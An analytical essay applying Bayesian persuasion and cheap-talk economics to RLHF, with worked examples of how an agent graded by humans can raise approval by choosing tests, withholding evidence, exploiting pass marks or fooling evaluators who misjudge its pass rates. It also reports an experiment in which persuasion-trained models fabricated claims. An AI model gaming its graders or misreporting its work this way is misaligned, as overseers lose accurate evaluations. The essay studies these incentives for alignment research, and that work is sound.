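# Incentives for learning agents to shape the beliefs of the humans who grade them

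## An agent whose reward depends on what its evaluator believes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on human judgement. People grade the system's outputs, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what earned high grades. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write down a formula for good work, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary. It shares a weakness with all grading by people. Graders judge work by what they believe about it, and they form that belief from the part they happen to see. The belief can be wrong, and whoever did the work often influences what the grader sees.

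Economists have modelled this situation since the early 1980s, with prosecutors, lobbyists and salespeople in place of the AI system. They call the better-informed party the sender and the other the receiver. Here the sender is the *agent*, which did the work and collects the reward. The receiver is the *evaluator*, a human or a model standing in for one, who sees some evidence, forms a belief and gives a *grade*: a number, an approval, or a preference for one piece of work over another. The problem is to determine when the agent gains by shaping the belief instead of improving the work, and what would remove that gain.

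### From a grade to a reward

In the simplest arrangement, a person watches the agent and scores each action, and the score is the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two early systems close to this. In COACH, a person's positive and negative feedback adjusted the agent's learning directly. In TAMER, people scored an agent's actions, and the system fitted a model to the scores and learned from that. The second design prevailed because of cost. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that deep reinforcement learning agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to grade all of it would be too expensive. In that paper, people compared pieces of behaviour, and a reward function fitted to their comparisons did the rest of the grading.

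For language models, the method has three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions by imitating good examples. Next they collect human comparisons between pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit a *reward model* to them, usually a second language model altered to output a single score. Finally, the first model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the first model to favour answers that score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the second step and 31,000 for the third.

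The step from comparisons to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B given their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Training then maximises the average score minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The penalty is included because the reward model is only a proxy, and optimising hard against a proxy tends to improve what it stands in for at first and then make it worse.

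Lambert gives two examples of the damage. Some models learned to repeat rare words that raised the score through a quirk of the reward model. Others learned to write long, confident answers that scored well without being more helpful. The first problem arises because the reward model fails to imitate human graders, so a more accurate one would fix it. The second may well arise because the reward model accurately imitates graders who are impressed by confidence, in which case more data from the same graders would not help.

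RLHF is now only one stage in training a leading model. In mathematics and programming, developers increasingly use rewards from programs that check the answer. These programs have their own faults, but they have no beliefs for an agent to influence. The incentive to influence an evaluator's beliefs arises wherever human judgement, or a model of it, sets the reward.

### Beliefs that average to the prior

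Suppose an agent has finished a job, such as a software repair, that is either sound or unsound. The evaluator knows that 30 per cent of such jobs are sound, so their *prior*, the probability they give to this job being sound before seeing any evidence about it, is 0.3. They update this to a *posterior* after seeing the evidence, and approve the job if the posterior is at least 0.5. This is the right rule for someone who minds approving bad work exactly as much as rejecting good work. The agent earns 1 for an approval and 0 otherwise. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, used the same numbers for a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the just verdict.

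Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{sound}) \times P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{evidence})}$$

The evidence might be the result of tests that sound jobs pass 90 per cent of the time and unsound jobs pass 20 per cent of the time. Sound jobs that pass make up 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of all jobs, and unsound jobs that pass make up 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so 41 per cent of jobs pass. After a pass, the evaluator's belief that the job is sound is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. After a failure, it is 0.03/0.59, or about 0.05. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05 = 0.30, which equals the prior.

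The posteriors must average to the prior. Multiplying each posterior by its frequency undoes the division in Bayes' rule and leaves the share of jobs that are sound and gave that result. These shares, 0.27 and 0.03, must add up to 0.3, the total share of sound jobs. The same holds for any *signalling policy*, meaning any rule, random or not, that fixes what the evaluator will see in each state of the world. The pair of pass rates above is one such policy. Economists call a spread of posteriors with this property "Bayes plausible", a standard idea that Liang's (2022) graduate lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, cover alongside Bayes' rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved the more surprising converse, that some signalling policy produces any given spread of posteriors that averages to 0.3. Averaging to the prior is therefore the only restriction that rational updating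 imposes.

All this assumes that the evaluator knows the agent's policy. Suppose the agent has found a way to get unsound jobs through the tests 60 per cent of the time, but the evaluator still thinks the figure is 20 per cent. Now 69 per cent of jobs pass. The evaluator still assigns a probability of 0.66 that a job is sound after a pass and 0.05 after a failure, so the average belief rises to 0.47 although the work is no better. An evaluator who knew about the change would assign 0.39 after a pass and 0.10 after a failure. These average to 0.30, as they should, and because neither reaches 0.5, this evaluator would approve nothing.

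### Two sources of gain

The example contains two separate reasons why an agent might profit from managing a belief.

One source of the incentive is an approval threshold. If the evaluator instead reported the posterior as the grade, the agent would average 0.3 under every signalling policy the evaluator understood, so it would gain nothing by choosing one over another. With a threshold, the evaluator approves no jobs when there is no evidence, and approves the 30 per cent that are sound when the evidence is perfect. With the imperfect tests, they approve all 41 per cent that pass, a third of which are unsound, even though they have reasoned correctly. A failed test lowers the belief from 0.3 to 0.05, but this doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the evaluator would have rejected the job at 0.3 anyway. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor who chooses the best possible investigation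 gets convictions in 60 per cent of cases, although the judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent.

So the condition is that the grade is not linear in the evaluator's belief. Non-linearity is not always bad for the evaluator. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender does best by revealing everything when its payoff curves upwards as the belief rises, and by revealing nothing when its payoff flattens out.

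The second source, which doesn't require a threshold, is an evaluator who is *wrong about how the agent behaves*. In the example above, an agent graded on the posterior itself would have raised its average from 0.30 to 0.47 only because the evaluator assumed the wrong pass rate. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what the agent did, and in their model this source appears alone. Their evaluator compares pieces of work by expected value, averaged over what might have happened unseen. That average is linear in the evaluator's belief, so the agent gains nothing from the shape of the grade. Accordingly, they find that the inferred reward matches the true one if the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly. They also call that case unrealistic, which seems right because training keeps changing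 the policy, and the evaluator's idea of it dates from an earlier version.

When the evaluator uses a threshold and is also mistaken about the pass rates, the agent in the example gets 69 per cent of its jobs approved. The two problems need separate fixes. Replacing approvals with a grade equal to the evaluator's belief would remove the threshold but not the mistake. Telling the evaluator the true pass rates would correct the mistake, but an agent that can choose its tests in advance may still choose ones that exploit the threshold. Fresh feedback may not correct the mistake. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports that collecting comparisons during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the fitted reward function. That works when people can see what the fitted function got wrong. If they are also relying on the old pass rate, their new comparisons will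 carry the same error.

### Four ways to influence the belief

Economists model different kinds of influence separately. An agent doing a software task could choose in advance which tests will run, with the results going straight to the evaluator, or it could claim in its summary that it checked everything carefully. It could also leave a failing log out of its report, or write code that suits the tests and does little else. The table lists these with the economists' name for each.

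| Way of influencing the belief | What the agent controls | Who is committed to what | What the evaluator can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding in advance what the evaluator will see (*Bayesian persuasion*) | The signalling policy, before it knows how the job turned out | The agent, to the policy and to passing on the result | The policy and the result |
| Making claims that no one can check (*cheap talk*) | The wording, after it knows how the job turned out | No one | Nothing |
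| Withholding checkable evidence (*disclosure*) | Which pieces of evidence to show | No one | Each piece shown, but not whether others exist |
| Acting on the evidence itself (*signal jamming*) | Hidden effort that makes the evidence look better | No one | The evidence as it appears, but not the effort behind it |

*Commitment* here means being bound to a rule that one cannot change later. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, fit the first three rows into a single game. The sender publicly announces a signalling policy, then learns the truth and may privately revise the policy. With some probability the message comes from the announced policy, and otherwise it comes from the revised one. When that probability is zero, the game is cheap talk if the sender can say anything, and disclosure if the sender can hide evidence but not forge it. When the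 probability is one, the game is Bayesian persuasion. The theory predicts that more commitment makes uncheckable messages more informative and checkable ones less so, and when Fréchette and colleagues had people play the game in a laboratory, behaviour moved in both predicted directions. Whether an evaluator learns more when an agent can bind itself therefore depends on what the evaluator can check.

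The evaluator has an advantage over the judge in the economics example, because a developer chooses what to reward, whereas a judge has to take the prosecutor's goals as given. But heavily penalising the agent for leaving anything out is not enough. Someone has to notice the omission, and an agent can avoid the penalty by reporting falsely on every point.

### Incentive, learned behaviour and intention

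The claim that an agent gains by misleading its evaluator is about the agent's reward. It doesn't imply that any particular system misleads anyone, or intends to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provides definitions that distinguish these claims.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour when the behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives during training. Carroll and colleagues also describe a more formal test that uses a causal diagram. The agent has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. In RLHF, a path always runs through the evaluator's belief, since even honest, good work earns its grade by convincing someone. The diagram therefore shows that the agent can affect its reward by influencing the belief, but not whether manipulating the belief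 earns more reward than doing the task well. That comparison requires calculations using priors, posteriors and grades.

Carroll and colleagues note that a system may never learn to do what it has an incentive to do, because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because it gets stuck in a solution that is only locally best. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits without being rewarded for them, by imitating the novels and arguments in its training text. Still, they expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and they think RLHF probably gives a model an incentive to win graders' approval by any means available.

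*Intention* is a stricter condition still. On one definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition is not meant as a claim about minds or moral status. One proposed test is to change how the system's actions affect a person and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intention, partly because they cannot easily tell what effect a language model expects its words to have. Deception, in the usual sense, requires an intention to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Manipulation is broader and can work through true statements, as when someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes.

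An experiment in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) shows why these distinctions matter. Small language models were trained to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with another language model as the juror. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the rise in the juror's stated belief in guilt. With a sceptical juror whose starting belief in guilt was 0.1, training increased one model's average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 and its fabricated claims from about one per trial to more than six. Because this reward is linear in the belief, the average rise would have been zero if the juror had an accurate prior and understood the prosecutor correctly. The juror must therefore have been wrong about something. Part of the error may lie in the starting belief, which the experimenters assigned,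 and not in the juror's view of the prosecutor.

The incentive and the learning in that experiment are clear, but intention is harder to establish. The reward depended on the juror's belief, whether or not the model could tell that the claim was false. Wei and colleagues took claims that the models had fabricated and asked the models, both during the trial and outside it, whether each was true given the evidence. Sometimes a model recognised that the claim was unsupported, which points to deception. At other times it accepted its own fabrication as fact, and later versions were worse than earlier ones at spotting the same fabrications.

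## Choosing in advance what the evaluator will see

An agent that picks the tests for its own software repair also controls how much anyone can learn about the repair, and it can pick them before it knows whether the repair works. In Bayesian persuasion, the evaluator knows which tests the agent picked and sees every result. This evaluator is never wrong about how the agent behaves, so anything the agent gains must come from how the grade depends on the evaluator's belief about the repair.

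### Choosing a spread of beliefs

For a repair that is either sound or unsound, a signalling policy consists of the probabilities $\pi(s \mid \text{sound})$ and $\pi(s \mid \text{unsound})$ for every possible result $s$. There are far too many policies to search one by one. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the problem manageable by looking only at the beliefs that each policy produces.

They can do this because a result affects the agent's reward only through the posterior. A ten-page log and a one-word verdict earn the same grade if both leave the evaluator 60 per cent sure that the job is sound. And the agent can produce any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior. To make the posterior $m_s$ occur with frequency $\tau_s$, starting from a prior $m_0$, it runs Bayes' rule backwards:

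$$\pi(s \mid \text{sound}) = \frac{m_s\,\tau_s}{m_0}, \qquad \pi(s \mid \text{unsound}) = \frac{(1-m_s)\,\tau_s}{1-m_0}$$

Let $v(m)$ be the agent's reward when the evaluator's belief is $m$. The agent's problem is then to choose posteriors and frequencies that solve

$$\max \sum_s \tau_s\, v(m_s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s \tau_s\, m_s = m_0$$

The agent never needs more kinds of result than there are grades, so two are enough for a pass-or-fail grade. If several results lead to approval, the agent can replace them with a single result, "approve", and the evaluator will still approve, because approving was the right response to each of them.

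### The concave closure

The solution is easiest to see on a graph of $v$, with the belief along the bottom and the reward up the side. Suppose a policy produces two posteriors. The agent's average reward then lies on the straight line between the two corresponding points of the graph, directly above the prior. Policies with more posteriors average more points. Together, these averages fill the convex hull of the graph, written $\text{co}(v)$, and the best the agent can do is the highest point of the hull above the prior:

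$$V(m) = \sup\{z : (m, z) \in \text{co}(v)\}$$

This function is the *concave closure* of $v$, the smallest concave function that is never below $v$. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph of $v$. The agent's best average reward is $V(m_0)$. If it reveals nothing, its reward is $v(m_0)$, so it can gain from informing the evaluator exactly when $V(m_0) > v(m_0)$ at the prior $m_0$.

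In the running example, where the prior is 0.3, the graph is flat at 0 up to the approval threshold of 0.5, then jumps to 1. The string runs straight from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so $V(m) = 2m$ on that stretch and $V(0.3) = 0.6$. It touches the graph at beliefs of 0 and 0.5, which are therefore the posteriors to aim for. If the belief 0.5 occurs with frequency $\tau$ and the belief 0 the rest of the time, the average is $0.5\tau$. This must equal 0.3, so $\tau = 0.6$. The backwards formula then gives the tests:

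$$\pi(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.3} = 1, \qquad \pi(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsound}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.7} = \frac{3}{7}$$

Out of 100 jobs, all 30 sound ones pass, along with 30 unsound ones. The other 40, which are 4/7 of the unsound jobs, fail. The evaluator knows this and approves all 60 that pass, because a job that passes is as likely to be sound as not. (In the model, the evaluator approves when indifferent. If very slightly fewer unsound jobs passed, the evaluator would prefer to approve, and the agent would lose almost no approvals.) Under full disclosure, the evaluator would approve only the 30 sound jobs.

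Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this policy hold much more widely. First, an evaluator who gives the worst grade is certain that the work deserves it, because failing a sound job would lose the agent an approval it could have had. Second, an evaluator who approves is only just willing to, because if they were any more confident, the agent could get a few more bad jobs approved.

The evaluator does not benefit from this arrangement. They correctly approve 30 sound jobs and correctly reject 40 unsound ones, so they are right about 70 jobs in 100, the same as if they rejected every job without looking. With the imperfect tests considered earlier, which 90 per cent of sound jobs and 20 per cent of unsound jobs pass, they would be right about 83.

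Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication can get the agent an approval rate above 60 per cent if the evaluator understands how the agent communicates. The agent that got 69 per cent of its jobs approved managed this only because the evaluator had the pass rates wrong. In principle, an approval rate above the maximum shows that the evaluator is mistaken, but checking this requires knowing the true share of sound jobs.

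### Pass marks, star ratings and scores

The same method works for other grading rules. In the table, the prior probability that a job is sound is always 0.3, and every rule assigns 1 to a job known to be sound and 0 to a job known to be unsound. Full disclosure therefore always gives an expected grade of 0.30.

| Reward when the evaluator's belief is $m$ | Silence | Full disclosure | Agent's best policy |
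|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at 0.5 or above | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| $m$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30, under every policy |
| $m^2$ | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30, by full disclosure |
| $\sqrt{m}$ | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55, by silence |
| $m$ rounded to the nearest quarter | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.425 |
| Majority vote of three graders of varying strictness | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The rows for $m$, $m^2$ and $\sqrt{m}$ illustrate the general rule. If $v$ is convex, curving upwards like $m^2$, a line between two points of its graph lies above the graph. Spreading the beliefs out then raises the average reward, so the agent does best by revealing everything. If $v$ is concave, like $\sqrt{m}$, the line lies below the graph and the agent does best by revealing nothing. If $v$ is a straight line, all policies earn the same. A pass mark makes $v$ neither convex nor concave, and the agent then does best by revealing some information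 but not all.

Making a grade more convex does not always make the agent more informative. In *The Comparative Statics of Persuasion*, Sinander and Curello identify the kind of increase in convexity that leads a sender to choose a signal that is no less informative. Guaranteeing a more informative signal requires further conditions on the payoff.

With a star rating, the grade rises in several small jumps instead of the pass mark's single large one. Suppose the evaluator rounds their belief to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with ties going up. The agent's best policy produces a belief of 0.125 three times in ten and 0.375 the rest of the time. Each belief is exactly halfway between two levels, so they round up to 0.25 and 0.5, and the average grade is 0.425 for work that deserves 0.3. With eleven levels the average falls to 0.35, and with 101 levels to 0.305. This fits a general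 result of Kamenica and Gentzkow's. When there are finitely many grades and the agent has something it would like the evaluator to know, it can do better than by revealing nothing at almost every prior, but its gain may become arbitrarily small as the number of grades increases. If the evaluator always rounds down instead, the grade never exceeds the belief, so the average can't exceed 0.3 under any policy.

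The last row of the table shows how a majority vote can turn a harmless rule into a harmful one. Suppose graders' pass marks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent doesn't know which grader it will get. A grader picked at random approves with probability $m$, since that is the share of graders whose pass mark is $m$ or lower. The expected reward is therefore linear in $m$, even though each grader uses a threshold. If three graders decide by majority vote, the probability of approval becomes $3m^2 - 2m^3$, which curves upwards at first and then flattens. The agent now does best by producing beliefs of 0 and 0.75, which means passing one unsound job in seven. Rewarding the agent with the share of votes in favour would have kept the rule linear.

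Economists call this convex-then-concave shape an S-shape, and a blurred pass mark generally has it. If quality varies continuously and the evaluator cares only about its expected value, the agent's best policy is *upper censorship*, as *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) explains. The agent reports the exact quality of anything below some cut-off and lumps together everything above it. A coding agent facing such a grade would therefore report its worst failures accurately but make its mediocre work indistinguishable from its best. The same paper finds that when the agent must meet a minimum standard of informativeness, a stricter standard widens the range of quality that it reveals in full.

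For a developer, the relevant curve is the final reward as a function of the evaluator's belief. An evaluator might report an honest probability, which is linear in the belief, but the training system might then convert that report into a win or a loss against a competing answer, making the reward nonlinear. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the same point by splitting the curve in two. The agent's incentive depends on how the evaluator's action responds to the belief and how the agent's payoff responds to the action.

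Evaluators' reasoning errors can also make the payoff curve nonlinear. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) considers receivers who systematically distort Bayes' rule, and shows that the concave closure still gives the sender's best payoff if $v$ is replaced by the sender's payoff at the distorted belief. Suppose an evaluator reports their belief as the grade but treats anything above 90 per cent as certain. The grade is nominally linear, but it jumps from 0.9 to 1 at that threshold, so the agent can average 0.33 by making a third of its jobs look just over 90 per cent likely to be sound.

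### What a linear grade leaves out

When the grade equals the evaluator's belief, the agent gains nothing by hiding information, but it has no reason to reveal it either, because silence also earns 0.3. If informing the evaluator has any downside for the agent, even a little time spent running tests or writing up results, silence is strictly better.

*Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) adds such costs to the model. The sender's cost is proportional to the expected fall in uncertainty, measured in the main example by entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. With a pass mark, the agent accepts some cost because it gets no approvals unless it changes the evaluator's mind. In the prosecutor example, a cost parameter of 2 reduces convictions from 60 to 43 per cent. Proving innocence beyond doubt now costs too much, so the prosecutor chooses an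 investigation that leaves the judge with a belief in guilt of either 0.15 or 0.5. At a cost parameter of 10, the prosecutor doesn't investigate. The judge is equally well off in all these cases, because the prosecutor's evidence never benefits them. With a linear grade, the agent has no expected gain from informing the evaluator, so it stays silent however small the cost.

A convex grade gives the agent a positive reason to inform the evaluator. With $m^2$, full disclosure scores 0.21 more than silence, so the agent will give up as much as 0.21 to disclose everything. But $m^2$ still rises with the belief, so the agent can still gain from the other source, an evaluator who is wrong about the agent. With the earlier tests, an agent graded on $m^2$ averages 0.18. If it secretly raises the pass rate of unsound jobs from 20 to 60 per cent and the evaluator doesn't notice, it averages 0.30. Changing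 the curvature affects what an agent wants a well-informed evaluator to see, but it doesn't stop the agent from gaining by fooling a badly informed one.

Another way to give the agent a reason to inform is to make its reward depend partly on the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow study a lobbyist who funds research for a politician. The politician picks a policy equal to their expectation of $\omega$, the policy that is best for society. The lobbyist wants $\alpha\omega + (1-\alpha)\omega^*$, a blend of the best policy and a fixed target $\omega^*$, and loses the squared distance between that and the politician's choice. Once the algebra is done, the only part of the lobbyist's payoff that research can affect is

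$$(2\alpha - 1)\,(E[\omega])^2$$

where $E[\omega]$ is the politician's expectation after reading the research. If $\alpha$ is above one half, this is convex and the lobbyist funds a fully revealing study. If $\alpha$ is below one half, it is concave and the lobbyist funds nothing. The extremity of the target makes no difference, since it lowers the lobbyist's payoff by an amount that no study can change. I would be wary of carrying the exact cut-off over to other reward functions, but the abruptness is worth noticing: a small change in how much an agent's reward tracks the truth could move it from telling the evaluator everything to telling them nothing.

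### What the agent gains by binding itself

The 60 per cent policy requires the agent to let 4/7 of its unsound jobs fail. Once it knows that a particular job is unsound, it would prefer that job to pass too. If it could change the result at that point, every job would pass, so the evaluator would learn nothing from a pass and would reject every job.

Kamenica and Lin (2024) prove in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that, apart from knife-edge cases, a sender benefits from commitment exactly when a committed sender benefits from randomising. In the prosecutor example, the conviction rate is zero with cheap talk, 30 per cent if the prosecutor can commit but must treat all innocent defendants alike, and 60 per cent if the prosecutor can also randomise. Roughly, if the best policy involves no randomising, then in every state the sender prefers the action it gets to any other action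 its messages could produce, since otherwise it would gain by occasionally sending a different message. Such a sender has no temptation to deviate from the policy, so committing to it adds nothing. With two possible actions and many states, commitment has no value for about a quarter of all possible combinations of preferences.

The randomness can come from irrelevant details instead of a coin toss. Kamenica and Lin apply their result to a school that wants employers to hire its students. They find that if the school benefits from committing to a grading policy, it prefers to give different grades to students who are alike in every way that matters. A test suite could have the same effect if it covers only some parts of a program and bugs are equally serious everywhere, because whether an unsound repair passes then depends on where the bug is.

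An agent can keep the benefit of commitment even when nobody watches which tests it runs, as Arieli and Stewart (2025) show in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. They break the commitment assumption into three parts: the receiver knows which experiments the sender chose, the receiver sees all the results, and the sender can't forge results. They then drop the first two, so the sender privately runs a number of experiments unknown to the receiver and shows only the results it likes. There is still an equilibrium in which the sender gets its full persuasion payoff, provided that it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has some response, such as rejection, that is bad enough for the sender.

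With the running numbers, suppose the agent can run two independent tests and show the better result. Sound jobs always pass, and unsound jobs pass each test with probability 0.244. An unsound job then passes at least one test with probability $1 - 0.756^2$, or about 3/7, and the evaluator approves 60 per cent of jobs, as before. Each test has to be more demanding than the single test it replaces because the evaluator knows that a pass may be the better of two results and discounts it accordingly.

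### How much the evaluator can learn

In the running example, the agent's best policy leaves the evaluator no better off than with the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, ask how far this result extends when there are many things to judge. In their model, the state is a string of $n$ bits, which could represent $n$ jobs, each sound (1) or unsound (0). An AI system sees the whole string and commits to a signalling policy. A human who knows the prior and the policy then guesses every bit. The human scores a point for each correct guess, and the AI scores a point for each bit the human guesses to be 1.

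Let $R_0$ be the human's expected score from the prior alone, and $R_{\max}$ their highest expected score under any policy that is optimal for the AI. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

$$R_{\max} \le \frac{n + R_0}{2}$$

The right-hand side is halfway between the prior-only score and a perfect one, so at least half of the errors the human would make without help remain. Guessing from the prior gets at least half the bits right, so $R_{\max}$ is at most 3/2 of $R_0$. The word "guarantees" in the title could mislead, because this is a limit on how useful the AI can be. The only guarantee in the other direction is that a human who understands the policy can't do worse than with the prior alone.

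To prove this, let $S$ be the AI's expected score, $R$ the human's, and $P$ the expected number of sound jobs. The two scores add up to at most 2 for a sound job. They add up to exactly 1 for an unsound job, because either the AI gets its approval or the human is right to reject. Summing over all $n$ jobs gives $R + S \le n + P$, so a higher score for the AI lowers the limit on the human's score.

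The remaining step is to find a lower bound on how often the AI can win approval. The AI can draw a second, fictitious string at random from the prior and show the human both strings without revealing which is real. Each is equally likely to be the real one, so any job marked sound on either string is at least 50 per cent likely to be sound, and the human approves it. A job whose prior probability of being sound is $p$ therefore wins approval with probability $1 - (1-p)^2$. This is at least halfway between $p$, its approval rate under full disclosure, and the smaller of $2p$ and 1, the most the AI could get for that job taken alone. The AI's best policy does at least as well, and putting that into $R + S \le n + P$ gives the bound.

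If the jobs are independent under the prior, the human gains nothing, because the AI repeats the 60 per cent trick on each job separately. Yachbes and Tardos also cover priors close to independent. If every string has at least $1 - \eta$ times the probability it would have under independence, then $R_{\max}$ is at most $R_0 + \eta n$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the human's score can rise by no more than 20 per cent.

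Correlation between jobs can help the human, because evidence about one job then shifts the belief about others, and the AI can't set every belief where it wants. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six bits. Treating the bits separately would give the AI a score of 5.8, but the correlations limit it to 5. The human gains the 0.8 points the AI loses, and the human's score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The best possible constant therefore lies between 39/31 and 3/2, but nobody has yet found its exact value.

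These results assume an AI that knows the full state and a human who values each correct answer equally and separately. Yachbes and Tardos list both as assumptions to relax. The assumption about the human matters a good deal for software, where one undetected fault can make all the correct judgements worthless.

### When the developer chooses the reward

As already mentioned, a developer can penalise an AI system during training for leaving anything out. This is an obvious objection to predicting how much the system will disclose from the curvature of its reward, as an economist familiar with this literature might hope to do.

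The reply is right about what the model permits. Kamenica and Gentzkow note in a footnote that if both sides can commit, and there is an action that the sender likes least, the receiver can force full disclosure by promising to take that action whenever any uncertainty remains. A stricter pass mark is a milder version of this threat. If the pass mark $t$ is above the prior of 0.3, the agent's best policy gets a share $0.3/t$ of its jobs approved. Raising the mark from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts approvals from 60 in 100 to about 33, of which about three are unsound, so the evaluator judges 97 jobs in 100 correctly instead of 70.

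But the evaluator has to stick to the threat. Someone who minds both kinds of error equally will want to approve a job that is 60 per cent likely to be sound, whatever they promised. An agent that expects them to give in will go back to supplying just enough evidence to raise their belief to 50 per cent. Automated grading may help, since a program with a fixed pass mark will reject anything below it.

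The threat also assumes that the agent *can* remove the uncertainty. If the best tests available are the imperfect ones considered earlier, no result will raise the belief above 0.66. An evaluator with a pass mark of 0.9 would then reject everything and be right 70 times in 100, compared with 83 if they used the tests sensibly. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this problem by defining the state as the most informative signal that the sender could generate. This works in theory, but a developer would have to know what the agent could have found out before deciding whether to punish it for not saying more.

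Someone must also list the possible states beforehand. "Sound" and "unsound" cover every case, but a developer can't be sure of listing everything that might be wrong with a program, and an evaluator who never thought of a particular fault can't tell that the agent has left it out. The developer can narrow the question until the list is manageable, but will then learn only about what is on it.

Finally, the penalty is for saying too little, and Bayesian persuasion does not model false statements. It assumes that test results are genuine and that the evaluator responds to them only by updating a belief. A language model that writes its own account of its work can include false claims, and it can influence the evaluator in ways other than changing a belief.

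## Claims the evaluator cannot check, and framing

A coding agent usually ends a task with a written summary, in which it might claim that the repair is low-risk or that it considered every edge case. If nobody can check these claims, the agent can make them whether or not they are true. This is cheap talk, and an evaluator who understands the agent's incentives should often ignore it. The agent can also, without misreporting any facts, offer a flattering explanation of test results that the evaluator has already seen. This can work even when the agent knows nothing that the evaluator doesn't.

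### An agent that wants slightly more than it deserves

The standard model of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), and MIT OpenCourseWare's 2024 lecture *Cheap Talk* starts from it. The quality of the work, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows $\theta$ and sends a message, and the evaluator responds with a grade $a$. The evaluator loses $(a-\theta)^2$, so it wants the grade to match the quality. The agent loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so it wants a grade that exceeds the quality by a fixed bias $b$.

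Exact reports don't survive this disagreement. If the evaluator believed them, an agent with a bias of 0.1 would report work worth 0.5 as worth 0.6. The agent can credibly report only which of several intervals the quality falls in, and the evaluator then gives the midpoint of that interval. For these reports to be honest, an agent whose work lies exactly on a cut-off $t_i$ must be indifferent between the grades on either side. Its ideal grade, $t_i + b$, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

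$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2} + \frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives

$$t_{i+1} - t_i = (t_i - t_{i-1}) + 4b$$

so each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it, and the agent is vaguer about good work than about bad. The intervals must also fit between 0 and 1. If the first has length $L$, then $N$ of them cover $NL + 2N(N-1)b$, which must equal 1. Since $L$ has to be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$.

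With a bias of 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the agent can use at most two. The first has length 0.3 and the second 0.7. The agent in effect reports whether quality is below or above 0.3, and the evaluator gives 0.15 or 0.65. An agent whose work is worth exactly 0.3 would like a grade of 0.4, halfway between the two grades. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven intervals. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the evaluator learns nothing.

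The bias doesn't raise the agent's average grade. With two intervals, the average is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, the same as if the agent had said nothing. The bias also harms the agent, whose expected loss is 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it could commit to reporting the exact quality.

Talk can convey no more than these intervals. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the evaluator ignores the messages and so the agent has no reason to put information in them.

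### An agent that always wants a higher grade

Crawford and Sobel's agent prefers a grade of 0.3 to one of 0.9 if its work is worth 0.2, and this partial agreement with the evaluator makes its reports credible. An agent trained to maximise its grade prefers a higher one whatever its work is worth. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) explains why the evaluator then learns nothing from the agent's messages. If some message earned a better response than silence, the agent would send it every time, so the message would carry no information.

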